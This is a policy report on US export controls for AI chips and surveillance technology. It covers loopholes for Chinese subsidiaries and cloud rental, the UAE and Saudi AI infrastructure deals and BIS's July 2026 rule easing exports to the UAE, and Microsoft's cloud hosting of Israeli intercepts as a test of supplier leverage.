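In November 2023, BIS began requiring a licence to sell advanced AI chips to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent was in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The requirement applied wherever the buyer itself was, so it covered a Malaysian subsidiary of a Beijing company. In January 2025 the Biden administration folded it into the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for the most advanced chips worldwide. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the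 Diffusion Rule, but it did not say clearly whether the older requirement still applied.

After chip sellers had waited a year for clarification, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated 31 May, which explains that the 2023 license requirement had always covered Chinese-owned subsidiaries outside China. A spokesperson told Quartz (2026) that BIS was only clarifying existing rules. *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026), from FDD, a hawkish Washington think tank, interprets the guidance as an admission that BIS had left a gap open for more than a year. Nobody has published a reliable count of the chips involved. Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole that allowed Chinese-owned subsidiaries located outside China to buy* reports an estimate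 in the hundreds of thousands from a single unnamed source.

If BIS is right about the law, the sellers broke it and BIS should have many cases to pursue. If the sellers were instead entitled to think that the requirement had lapsed, the chips were bought in good faith and the government made the mistake. The guidance does not settle which is true. Under it, genuine data centre operators need not stop using or servicing the chips they have "until further notice". This is understandable, because an order to unplug the chips would hit customers who had nothing to do with the purchase, but it leaves them with the companies that the rule was meant to keep them from. Bill Huizenga, a Republican congressman, pressed Kessler on this point at a hearing in July, according to Legis1 (2026).

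The 2023 requirement covers only advanced chips. While BIS's affiliates rule is suspended, subsidiaries of companies on the Entity List can still buy other goods freely.

### Rented computing power

Until November 2026, a company that could not buy an AI chip could rent one. Even firms under American sanctions could use American cloud services, according to Biometric Update's *American companies fed China's growing surveillance network, report shows*, an account of the AP investigation.

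Members of Congress tried early and repeatedly to close the gap. In September 2024 the House passed a Remote Access Security Act, which would have let BIS control remote access as it controls exports, but the bill died in the Senate. In October 2025 the Associated Press reported that lawmakers had tried and failed four times in little over a year to stop China from renting restricted chips. More than 100 lobbyists for technology companies and their trade associations had worked on the proposals, according to their disclosure reports. The reports show the industry's strong interest, but not what each lobbyist asked for or whether the proposals would have passed without the lobbying.

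The House passed the Remote Access Security Act again in January 2026. In June, Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and John Moolenaar, a Republican, still described the gap as open when they introduced a narrower bill, the Cloud Security Act. The news agency IANS explains in *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026) that current law prevents cloud companies from handing customer records to the government, so providers may be afraid to report a suspicious customer. The bill would let them report voluntarily. Moolenaar said it would require providers to verify who their users are, which goes well beyond the voluntary reporting the sponsors otherwise described.

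The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) then acted without waiting for Congress. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called its November 2026 rule the first policy response to a scandal involving Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to an overseas data centre that rents "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or other arms-embargoed countries. Data centres must identify their customers' direct and indirect owners. A separate part requires licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion, but exempts buyers with American parent companies if the exporter reports the sales. The rule took effect on 19 November, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

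The rule controls the chips but not their rental. BIS can refuse a data centre its next shipment, but it seems to have much less power over one that already has all the chips it needs. The rule also does not appear to cover a Chinese company that rents machines inside the United States, which is the main subject of the Cloud Security Act.

BIS wants to stop Chinese companies from training advanced models, which takes thousands of chips for weeks. Comparing faces with a police database takes far less computing power, so a police contractor could rent what it needs and stay below the threshold for a "significant" customer. The rule exempts commercial systems that recommend products or posts, because BIS thinks they don't pose a similar threat to national security.

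### Why officials allowed the sales

AP's October 2025 report also found that, under five administrations of both parties, the US government repeatedly allowed American firms to sell technology to Chinese police, government agencies and surveillance companies, and sometimes actively helped the firms do so. Besides rented chips, AP pointed to third-party resellers and gaps in the sanctions imposed after the Tiananmen killings.

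Officials had reasons for this beyond pressure from lobbyists. They shared the common hope that trade would loosen one-party rule, and they worried about losing sales to foreign rivals. BIS still says in its annual report that other countries' controls do not match its own in some areas, particularly for chipmaking machines. If a Japanese or Dutch company can fill an order that the United States refuses, American jobs are lost and the refusal may not hurt the Chinese buyer.

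Licences for blacklisted companies show how strong these considerations are. By BIS's count, the Biden administration granted more than 2,100 licences for companies on the Entity List, mostly for Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC. The Trump administration cites this figure as proof of "rubber-stamping" and says it granted only 16 such licences between April and December 2025. But it has also approved licences to export about $10 billion of Nvidia's H200 chips to China, according to Legis1, and FDD reports that the government takes a share of the revenue from some of these sales. In July, Kessler told the House committee that very few H200s had shipped.

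Diplomacy has also weakened enforcement. The pause in new Entity List entries began around the time of the trade truce with China, and Legis1 reports that critics in both parties saw it as a concession to Beijing. Officials may well put the supply of rare earths to American factories ahead of blacklisting one more camera company, and the people under surveillance have no representative in the negotiations.

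### Where controls have slowed a buyer

The best evidence that export controls sometimes have an effect despite these gaps is a leak from Geedge Networks, a Chinese censorship company. Geedge sells a commercial version of the Great Firewall inside China and has also supplied Myanmar, Pakistan, Ethiopia and Kazakhstan. Benson and Goldstein (2026), in *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas*, analysed its internal documents at Vanderbilt University.

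Geedge's researchers wanted to use large language models to combine people's locations, browsing and social contacts into profiles of individuals they considered "harmful", and to predict what those people would do next and with whom. This takes a lot of computing power. The company had Nvidia A800s, which Nvidia had slowed down to comply with the American export limits of October 2022. The United States restricted those chips as well a year later.

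In the 2024 documents, the researchers discuss "GPU limitations" (GPUs are the type of chip used for AI). They then turned to knowledge graphs, an older method that stores facts as a network of links, such as which person called which number, and needs far less computing power. They also looked for ways to get more out of their A800s by adapting existing models in two stages. Benson and Goldstein conclude that the company's progress "appears to have slowed".

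The evidence comes from the private minutes of the company's own researchers, who had no reason to exaggerate the effect of American policy there. But AI chips were scarce everywhere in those years, and Benson and Goldstein acknowledge surging demand within China, so some of the shortage would have existed without controls. The leaked documents stop in 2024, and nobody outside the company knows how accurate its predictions would have been with better chips, though a knowledge graph is enough to identify a dissident's friends.

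In *Procurement Documents Reveal AI Chip Workarounds*, Cheung also found signs in wider procurement records that the controls on the most advanced chips meaningfully constrained Chinese institutions until January 2026. Benson and Goldstein think the pressure has eased since Washington began approving H200 sales to vetted Chinese customers, partly because computing power supplied to one company frees up capacity for others. Beijing then blocked many of the orders to help its own chipmakers and gain leverage to get better chips.

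Export controls on AI chips restrict a product that is scarce, expensive and made by very few companies. Most surveillance equipment is widely available, inexpensive and made by many companies. C4ADS's *Hardwired Repression* (2026) describes a 2024 contract for the Yanqi Vocational Technical School in Xinjiang, which belongs to a paramilitary organisation under American sanctions. The contract specifies American processors, graphics cards and face-recognition hardware for a system that tracks students' movements, meals and curfew in real time. All the chips listed in the contract fall below the performance threshold for controlled AI chips.

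## AI infrastructure agreements with the UAE and Saudi Arabia

AI chips are one of the few general-purpose products that the United States controls closely, so the Gulf states could not carry out their AI plans without Washington's approval. From 2024, American officials used these controls to set terms for the UAE and Saudi Arabia. In July 2026, they dropped most of the terms for the UAE.

The agreements centre on two companies, neither of which is independent of its government. G42 is an Emirati AI company controlled by Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the brother of its president. Humain belongs to Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, and Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman launched it in May 2025.

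### Microsoft's investment in G42

In April 2024 Microsoft announced that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board, and G42 agreed to run its AI applications on Microsoft's cloud. American officials were mainly worried about China, because G42 had used Huawei equipment and invested in Chinese technology companies. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, had already said in December 2023 that the company would phase out Chinese hardware.

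The two companies also signed an assurance agreement worked out with both governments. Microsoft said the agreement committed them to follow rules on trade, security, responsible AI and business integrity. The trade and security rules address diversion, and the responsible AI rules might restrict misuse by the buyer. But the companies have not published the agreement, so outsiders can't tell whether it would stop G42 from building a system for the police.

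Microsoft also shipped chips to the UAE for its own data centres. In November 2025 it said it had accumulated the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100s, an older model, in the country and had licences for the equivalent of another 60,400. Because Microsoft runs these machines itself, it knows who its customers are and can cut them off.

### The AI Diffusion Rule and the May 2025 framework

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 divided countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies could buy advanced chips almost freely, and countries under an American arms embargo could buy almost none. The UAE, Saudi Arabia and most other countries were in the middle tier, which capped each country at roughly 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips over three years. Companies that met strict security standards could get more. American cloud companies with a worldwide authorisation had to keep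 at least three quarters of their computing power in the United States and allied countries, and no more than 7% in any other single country.

The caps would have limited the damage from diversion or misuse by reducing the number of chips available for either. But they applied equally to Switzerland and Saudi Arabia, and the Trump administration complained that the rule treated dozens of friendly countries as second-tier. The administration withdrew the rule on 13 May 2025, just before President Trump arrived in the Gulf. Sales to the UAE and Saudi Arabia still needed licences under older rules, so the withdrawal alone did not clear any chips for export there.

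Two days later the two countries' presidents unveiled a planned 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes it as the largest such project outside the United States, led by G42 in a consortium with American partners. The first phase is Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster. Under the partners' original plan, G42 would build it and OpenAI and Oracle would operate it.

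The campus was part of a wider framework between the two governments. The UAE agreed to cut AI ties with China and to invest in American data centres, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). American officials also said the UAE would tighten its protections against diversion. In August 2026 two senior House Democrats were still asking the Commerce Department for the text of any agreements on export controls. The terms officials have made public include no promise about how Emirati agencies will use the computing power.

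UAE government agencies are among the intended customers. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, said the finished cluster would have enough capacity to connect every government agency and commercial institution in the UAE to the most advanced AI models.

### The November 2025 licences

On 19 November 2025 the U.S. Department of Commerce authorised G42 and Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each. The approvals depended on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", and BIS was to monitor compliance.

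Both companies had wanted far more chips than were approved. G42 had sought 100,000 a year and Humain had announced plans for 600,000 over three years, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026). The approved chips were enough to fill a 100-megawatt data centre in each country. At that ratio, a 5-gigawatt campus would hold about 1.75 million chips, fifty times G42's allowance.

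Approval came six months after the framework. The Commerce Department reportedly pressed the UAE to fulfill its investment pledges first, and officials worried about G42's reported ties to Huawei. G42 had been arguing that it could be trusted to own the chips itself. In October, after reports that an earlier round of approvals had left it out, the company told Semafor that it had the protocols to house them safely (*G42 leans on security in US chip talks*, 2025).

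The main protocol is the Regulated Technology Environment, the set of technical and compliance rules under which G42 runs American chips. G42 says it pioneered the environment and won approval for it under Commerce Department and BIS guidelines. Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026) reported that the State Department called it "already operational" after US and UAE officials met in March 2026. G42 and its American partners were also exploring a "common operating picture", which usually means a shared display of what is happening in a system.

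Such a display could help against both dangers, since the logs that reveal a hidden Chinese customer also record what the interior ministry is running. But a compliance officer looking for unauthorised users has no reason to report a ministry that is an authorised one. The State Department's condition for further chips was "demonstrable security compliance", which tests how well G42 guards the technology.

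### What has been built and delivered

Only a "first batch" of chips had reached G42 by July 2026, according to Just Security. Construction is further along. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reports that G42's data centre company, Khazna, has finished and started commissioning the first two buildings, which will provide 200 megawatts. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks large data centres, estimates that those buildings will hold the computing power of about 253,000 H100s. It forecast that the full gigawatt would be running around the start of 2028.

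The war with Iran, which began in February 2026, has changed the plans for the rest of the Stargate UAE campus. Iranian attacks in March damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and in April Iran's armed forces released a video naming the campus as a possible target. It was meant to occupy 26 square kilometres near an air base that hosts American troops. Four people familiar with the project told Reuters that it would now probably become a network of sites around the country, with air defences and some underground buildings. G42 said that work was progressing as planned and that it continually reviews the project's specifics.

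Officials are also considering putting the most sensitive data, including the military's, inside mountains. That makes sense as protection against missiles, but it would probably also make the machines harder for American inspectors to visit, especially those that serve the armed forces.

Just Security's analysis suggests the war may slow the project more than export rules did. Before the war, connecting a 100-megawatt data centre took about 22 months in the UAE, slightly less than in the United States. If construction takes six months longer and costs 10% more, and insurers charge a modest war premium, the expected return falls below that of an American site.

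In Saudi Arabia, Humain received at least some chips in December 2025, and some government services were reportedly using them by the following summer. In September 2026, Humain began building the first 100 megawatts of a planned 1.5-gigawatt campus on the Red Sea coast, according to MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026). *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk* (Hancock, 2026) reported an October agreement with Nvidia for around 27,000 chips, with large-scale deployment from mid-2027. Elon Musk's company xAI also plans a 500-megawatt data centre with Humain. These projects are large compared with a police database, but well short of the scale first announced.

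### The rule of July 2026

On 10 July 2026, BIS moved the UAE into Country Group A:5 of the export rules, where most members are close American allies. It removed the UAE from Country Groups D:3 and D:4, which mark concerns about chemical and biological weapons and about missiles. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, in the Federal Register, contains the full text.

BIS kept the licence requirement for advanced AI chips going to the UAE but exempted a list of approved users, provided that every final recipient and user of the chips is on it. The same list also determines eligibility for License Exception Strategic Trade Authorization (STA), a standing rule that lets trusted countries receive many controlled goods, including some military equipment, without individual licences.

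| User in the UAE | AI chips without a licence | STA | End date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes | Yes | None |
| G42 and its subsidiary Core42 | Yes | No | 6 April 2027 |
| Eight American companies (Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI) and their subsidiaries | Yes | Yes | None |
| MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company | No, but BIS intends to review applications favourably | No | Not applicable |
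| Everyone else | No | No | Not applicable |

The agencies' approval does not cover state-owned companies or government contractors. This limit could matter a lot, because contractors often build and run police systems. A contractor would need a licence for its own chips. It is less clear whether it would need one to run chips that a ministry had bought, since BIS would have to decide whether the contractor had become an end user.

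BIS said that G42 and Core42 must become US companies by 6 April 2027 or apply again, but it did not define a US company. Morrison Foerster's *U.S.-UAE Cooperation Deepens, as BIS Eases Export Control Restrictions on UAE* (2026) interprets the term to mean a company headquartered in the United States. The binding text doesn't mention nationality. It ends the approval on that date unless BIS gives notice otherwise, so BIS has plenty of room to decide what will satisfy the requirement.

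Companies can apply to join the list by writing to BIS. The Commerce Secretary then has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. The Defense and Energy Departments, which may review ordinary licence applications, have no stated role in the decision.

Approval does not override the rules on forbidden end users and uses, such as the Entity List, and BIS can suspend any licence exception without notice. But the security and reporting terms of November 2025 were conditions of individual licences, which G42 no longer needs for new chips. Just Security warned that the limits on Chinese remote access had lapsed for the same reason. BIS's November 2026 rule on data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies may have restored part of that protection.

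Saudi Arabia received none of the concessions given to the UAE. The Saudi AI company Humain still needs export licences, so the United States can attach conditions to each of its purchases. Just Security expects Saudi Arabia and Israel to ask for the same treatment as the UAE.

### Fingerprint computers and internet surveillance systems

Most coverage of the rule concerned chips and military equipment, but the rule also eased sales of equipment made for police work. The Code of Federal Regulations' *License Exception Strategic Trade Authorization (STA)* covers goods controlled for several reasons, including crime control. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) bars most licence exceptions for crime-control items except in sales to a few allies, but the Code of Federal Regulations' *Restrictions on all License Exceptions* exempts STA from that bar.

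Before July, an American manufacturer needed a licence to sell a fingerprint computer to an Emirati federal ministry. BIS would have asked whether there was a risk that the ministry would use the computer to violate human rights, the test in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Crime control and detection*. Now the manufacturer can ship under STA if it tells the ministry how the product is classified, gives notice that it is using STA, and keeps records. BIS receives no application, so nobody carries out the human rights review. A private buyer would have to sign a statement promising not to pass the product to a forbidden user, but a government in Country Group A:5 doesn't have to sign anything.

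STA still excludes implements of torture and execution, restraints, short-barrelled shotguns and police infrared viewers. It is uncertain which bodies count as "government agencies of the UAE". The rule names the Ministry of Defence and the armed forces as examples, but does not mention police forces run by individual emirates, such as Dubai's.

The change also makes it easier to sell internet surveillance systems to the UAE. License Exception ACE covers hacking tools and the national monitoring systems that governments put on the control list in 2013, but it excludes government users in Country Group D. The UAE has left Group D, and *Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, has no other provision that would exclude Emirati agencies. An American company can therefore sell such a system to an Emirati ministry without a licence, as long as no other restriction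 applies.

The law firm Squire Patton Boggs reached the same conclusion in *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* (2026) and noted that BIS did not draw attention to this consequence. The bureau wrote only that "additional provisions" of ACE and another exception would become available. BIS may have overlooked the consequence or regarded it as a normal part of treating the UAE as a trusted partner.

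The opening is wider than the one for chips because ACE does not depend on the list of approved users. The old ban on government users also covered telephone and internet companies in which a government owned at least 25%. The UAE's largest operator is majority state-owned, and a monitoring system for a national network must connect to an operator's lines.

Two restrictions remain. ACE's permission condition rules out attacking a dissident's phone, but not monitoring a network whose operator cooperates. The separate control on equipment that is "primarily useful" for secret listening allows licence exceptions only when the equipment is for an American agency. Some internet surveillance systems probably fit that description and would still need a licence. The exporter is the first to judge which description fits its product, and it has a commercial reason to prefer the less restricted one.

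The reclassification also means that Emirati agencies would probably fall outside BIS's 2024 proposal on sales to intelligence agencies if BIS finalized it as written.

### The surveillance records of the two governments

The UAE has used spyware and imprisonment against its critics. In 2016 Citizen Lab found that someone had tried to infect the iPhone of Ahmed Mansoor, an Emirati human rights activist, with NSO Group's Pegasus. He had forwarded the suspicious messages to the researchers without opening the links. The authorities arrested him in 2017, and a court sentenced him in 2018 to ten years in prison for his social media posts. He received another long sentence in a mass trial in 2024. Americans working on Project Raven also hacked activists and journalists for the UAE. When an international group of newspapers reported on Pegasus in 2021, the Emirati foreign ministry said allegations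 that the UAE had targeted journalists and other individuals were false and without evidence.

G42 itself was linked to ToTok, a free messaging and video-calling app that spread quickly in the UAE in 2019, partly because the country blocked calls on WhatsApp and Skype. That December the *New York Times* reported that American officials, citing a classified intelligence assessment, believed the Emirati government was using the app to follow people's conversations, movements and contacts. The newspaper connected ToTok to DarkMatter, the company that had taken over Project Raven. The Associated Press later reported that G42 was the app's only registered shareholder. Peng Xiao, now G42's chief executive, had previously run a DarkMatter subsidiary.

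ToTok co-creator Giacomo Ziani denied that the app was a spying tool and told the Associated Press that he knew nothing of any links to Emirati intelligence. The UAE's telecommunications regulator said that Emirati law prohibits unlawful interception. Apple and Google removed the app from their stores.

The technical evidence is less clear than the headlines suggested. Patrick Wardle, a former US National Security Agency hacker who examined ToTok for the newspaper, found no hidden attack code. The app did what it claimed, and its users gave it access to their contacts, location and microphone, as they do with many other apps. If the American assessment is right, the spying happened on the servers, where nobody outside the company could see it. The ownership records tie G42 to the app but don't establish that G42 took part in any spying.

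A data centre raises the same difficulty on a larger scale. Even if its owner accurately describes the building, chips and services, a visitor won't learn what the operators do with the data.

In the best-documented Saudi case, a San Francisco jury convicted Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter employee, in 2022 of acting as an unregistered Saudi agent. Prosecutors accused a second employee, Ali Alzabarah, of looking up data on more than 6,000 accounts in 2015, but he left for Saudi Arabia and has not stood trial. American management did not protect Twitter's users, because the Saudi government could recruit people inside the company.

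Citizen Lab concluded in 2018 that an operator linked to Saudi Arabia had infected the phone of Omar Abdulaziz, a dissident in Canada, with NSO's spyware. Abdulaziz was in close contact with the journalist Jamal Khashoggi, whom Saudi agents murdered that October. NSO said its technology had nothing to do with the killing, and Saudi officials have denied using such spyware against people's phones. Saudi courts have also imposed very long sentences for online posts. Salma al-Shehab, a doctoral student at Leeds, received 34 years in 2022 for her Twitter activity. Courts later cut the sentence, and she left prison in 2025.

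No published evidence shows that either government has used chips from the new agreements for repression. Most of the chips are not yet running, and both governments carried out the earlier repression without them. That record is still relevant to licensing because it shows what these governments did with less capable tools.

### Which danger each safeguard addresses

| Safeguard | Diversion | Misuse by the buyer |
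|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and G42's assurance agreement | Yes, through its trade and security rules | Possibly, through the commitment to responsible AI |
| The UAE's promise to cut AI ties with China | Yes | No |
| Security and reporting terms in the November 2025 licences | Yes | Only if the reports show what customers run |
| G42's Regulated Technology Environment | Yes | It could reveal misuse, but its stated purpose is security |
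| American operators in the data centres | Yes, if they check their customers | Yes, if they are willing to refuse a ministry |
| The list of approved users in the UAE | Yes | No, because the government itself is on it |
| G42's April 2027 deadline | Yes, by bringing G42 closer to American law | Slightly, as a source of bargaining power |
| BIS's officer in the UAE and end-use checks | Yes | Rarely |
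| ACE's condition about permission | No | Yes for hacking, but not for monitoring a cooperative network |

Checks under STA closely track where goods go. According to BIS's *License Exception Strategic Trade Authorization (STA)* (2014), its officers routinely visit recipients and ask for the signed statement if an item has moved on to someone else. They do not ask for it if the item has stayed where it belongs, and a government recipient has no statement to produce.

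American operators are the only safeguard in the table that could regularly detect misuse and stop it. But they need the host government's permission to do business, and some will work in buildings it owns. An operator that refused to work for the interior ministry might lose the contract to serve the rest of the country. Operators may therefore be reluctant to stop misuse, which the table does not take into account.

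G42's promise to cut ties with China can make misuse easier to overlook. The company could keep that promise, pass every audit for Chinese equipment and personnel, and still sell face recognition to the local police without giving Washington a breach to object to.

### The arguments over the July rule

BIS based its decision mainly on the alliance with the UAE and did not mention human rights in its explanation. It cited decades of cooperation against Iran, the UAE's designation as a Major Defense Partner in 2024 and its "key role" in the American campaign against Iran in 2026. It also pointed to more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States and to the UAE's own export controls, which it called a regional model. An American export control officer in the country works with the Emirati authorities to watch for diversion.

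The change also had a commercial case. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, noted that it would create revenue for American companies, particularly in technology. BIS expected only about 50 fewer licence applications a year, but a single application can cover thousands of chips. Andrew Feldman, chief executive of the chipmaker Cerebras, told The Edge Singapore that it was good policy to keep those who "support our values" within the American technology ecosystem. Feldman had a commercial interest, since Cerebras has sold a great deal to G42, but his argument does not depend on that interest, and officials in both parties have made similar arguments.

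Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, said the UAE's new status would strengthen AI security and called some of the commentary on it inaccurate (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*). The rule partly supports his claim. BIS vets the companies on the list by name, G42's approval expires after nine months, and G42 cannot use STA. If G42 becomes an American company, the US government would have more direct authority over it than any licence condition provides. His argument is weaker because BIS granted the approval before the conversion and without the earlier security conditions.

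Two letters from Democrats in Congress set out the main objections. In a letter of 5 August, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote that the UAE is the only country in Group A:5 that belongs to none of the international export control regimes. She called it a leading transshipment hub for illicit trade in controlled technology. The web filters that reached Syria through Dubai in 2010 and 2011 are one example of that trade. She also cited press reports that Commerce Department staff had warned against the change, and that American intelligence had learned from intercepted communications that China meant to use G42 to steal American technology.

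Representatives Sydney Kamlager-Dove and Gregory Meeks followed with a letter on 19 August, complaining that the department had offered no evidence that the UAE had fully ended its AI cooperation with China (Office of Rep. Kamlager-Dove, 2026). They asked what had changed in Emirati conduct to justify the decision.

Some details in the letters are wrong. Warren wrote that G42 would get AI chips and "other sensitive U.S. technology" without licences, but the rule gives G42 only the chips. Kamlager-Dove and Meeks described Groups D:3 and D:4 as subject to American arms embargoes, but the group for embargoed countries is D:5, which did not include the UAE. These mistakes don't weaken the letters' main point that BIS asserted the UAE's reliability without publishing an assessment of it. Chavez pointed out in 2025 that the Trump administration's own AI Action Plan calls for robust enforcement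 of export controls.

The letters also cover the Trump family's business interests. According to the representatives, Sheikh Tahnoon bought 49% of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company that Trump's sons co-founded, days before Trump's inauguration in January 2025. The public learned of the purchase a year later. Warren put the investment at half a billion dollars, and the representatives wrote that about $187 million of it reportedly went to the Trump family. The family of Steve Witkoff, Trump's Middle East envoy, also helped found the company. At a hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, testified that he had not discussed export restrictions on the UAE with the company or the family. He did not answer the same question about Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

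The White House has long maintained that Trump has no conflict of interest because his children manage his businesses through a trust. That arrangement means little here, since the children's company received the money. The public evidence establishes a motive and a sequence of events, but not that the investment was made in exchange for chips. If the investment had simply secured the chips, it is hard to explain why G42 waited ten months for a licence and then got about a third of what it wanted for a single year. The Iran war is another possible explanation for the timing of the July rule. The UAE had taken Iranian fire as an American partner, and Just Security describes the rule as partly a reward for its support.

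Neither letter includes a question about what Emirati police or intelligence agencies might do with the chips, fingerprint computers or internet surveillance systems. Warren's seven questions cover diversion, weapons and the decision process, and the representatives' six cover diversion, the decision process and possible political influence. Critics of the rule and the Commerce Department therefore see the same danger, but disagree about whether the UAE can be trusted to keep American technology away from China.

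Squire Patton Boggs points out that the UAE's new status is purely administrative, so a later administration could revoke it as quickly as this one granted it. That would stop new shipments, but the chips already in the UAE would stay there.

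## How AI data centres differ from earlier surveillance equipment

Chips owned by a state-controlled company would keep working if the United States stopped new shipments, much as old Oracle databases kept working for the Beijing police. A foreign company that rents out its own machines can close the customer's account. The history of routers and databases is therefore a better guide to AI data centres run by state-controlled companies than to those run by foreign ones.

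### Routers, databases and AI clouds

AI data centres have much in common with earlier surveillance equipment. AI chips are general-purpose goods, like the databases that hospitals and police forces both use. In both cases the state is a major customer, and in the Gulf it also controls the companies buying the chips. The machines need software and fixes from their makers, as routers do. Outsiders also rarely see the harm, and much of the evidence from Syria and Xinjiang came from hackers or leaks.

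The table compares what a supplier can see and do after the sale.

| | Router | Database on police servers | Cloud run by a foreign company | AI chips owned by a local company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the supplier can see | At most, status messages and support requests | Support requests | Accounts, bills, and the amount of storage and computing each customer uses | Support requests |
| What the supplier can stop | Updates and repairs | Updates and repairs | The service itself | Updates, repairs and new chips |
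| What the customer keeps | The router | The software and the data | Whatever data it copies out in time | The chips, the data and its own copies of any models |

A cloud operator could also look for abuse by opening its customers' files, but most promise not to. Breaking that promise would weaken protection for newspapers and opposition parties as well as police ministries.

Microsoft's machines in the UAE belong in the cloud column. G42's own chips fit the last column better, although American partners may run some of them.

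### Microsoft and Unit 8200

The best test of a cloud operator's power over a state customer comes from Israel. Israel is a democracy, but the people it was surveilling were Palestinians in the West Bank and Gaza, who cannot vote in its elections.

In August 2025 three news organisations, including the *Guardian*, revealed that Israel's Unit 8200 was storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Unit 8200 is an intelligence unit that does roughly the same work as the US National Security Agency. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* draws on leaked Microsoft documents and 11 sources in Microsoft and Israeli intelligence.

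Unit 8200's own servers had room for the calls of tens of thousands of suspects. Yossi Sariel, who took command in 2021, wanted to store everyone's calls. A wave of attacks in 2015, many by teenagers unknown to the security services, had convinced him that watching known suspects was not enough. After he met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in late 2021, engineers from both organisations built a separate area of Azure for the unit. Sources described the goal as "a million calls an hour". By July 2025 the Israeli military had about 11,500 terabytes of data on Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands, equivalent to roughly 200 million hours of audio. The documents don't show how much of this data belonged to Unit 8200.

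Three intelligence sources said officers had used the recordings to plan air strikes in Gaza. Another said that when the army wanted to arrest someone in the West Bank but lacked a good enough reason, it looked for an excuse in the recordings. Several insisted that the project had saved Israeli lives by exposing planned attacks. The army told the reporters that it complies with international law, and later denied that Microsoft had worked with it on storing or processing data.

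Microsoft had already announced in May 2025 that, after interviewing dozens of employees, it had found no evidence that Israel's defence ministry had broken its terms of service (Microsoft, 2025). It noted that it cannot see what customers do on their own servers or on other companies' clouds. That limit doesn't explain why its review found no misuse, because the recordings were on Microsoft's servers.

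After the August reports, Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate. The lawyers worked from Microsoft's own financial records, internal documents and messages, without opening the ministry's files. They found evidence that the ministry stored data in the Netherlands and used AI services. On 25 September, Smith (2025) told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions, including cloud storage and AI services. Smith, who is on G42's board, said the *Guardian*'s sources had information that Microsoft could not access because of its privacy commitments.

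Privacy explains only part of what Microsoft missed. The unit reportedly told executives at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary that its servers were full and that the files were audio. "You don't have to be a genius to figure it out," one intelligence source said. Davies and Abraham (2026) reported in *Microsoft to tighten human rights measures after inquiry* that senior people at Microsoft feared some Israeli employees had not been fully open with headquarters. Several of the employees managing the unit's projects had served in it or were still reservists. Microsoft says its leadership, which had the authority to stop the project, did not know about the recordings, but others in the company could probably have guessed what the project was.

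Microsoft's decision also came too late to separate the unit from its data. According to CBS News' *Microsoft blocks Israel's use of some services after review over mass surveillance*, sources told the *Guardian* that as much as 8,000 terabytes of intercepted calls appeared to have left the Netherlands within days of the first report, more than a month before the cut-off. The unit reportedly planned to move them to Amazon's cloud. Neither Amazon nor the army commented on this. Israeli military officials said the unit had backed up the data and the cut-off had not damaged the army's capabilities. They had an obvious reason to play down the effect, and the unit did lose a system engineers had spent years adapting to its needs.

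Microsoft said in its five-page final report, *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, that the factual findings had not changed. It promised stricter reviews before it signs national-security contracts, periodic reviews of how its policies apply as circumstances change, and closer scrutiny of its staff's foreign security clearances. Employees can also report concerns anonymously. These measures address the failures inside the company, but Microsoft announced no routine technical check of its storage and billing records that would flag a similar project. In May, EFF and four other rights groups had asked Microsoft to publish the investigation's findings.

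Berger (2025), in *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role*, argues that companies like Microsoft now have the power to limit state surveillance, and that courts and internal watchdogs often cannot be relied on to do so. But he warns that if companies often cut off security agencies, the agencies, especially foreign ones, may stop depending on them. One way for a government to avoid being cut off is to own the chips, and the Gulf states' sovereign AI partnerships give them more ownership than an ordinary cloud contract would.

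### How many chips it takes to read a country's messages

Washington has also tried to limit the number of chips it sends to the Gulf. Such a limit would prevent the buyer from misusing the chips only if surveillance needed a large share of them.

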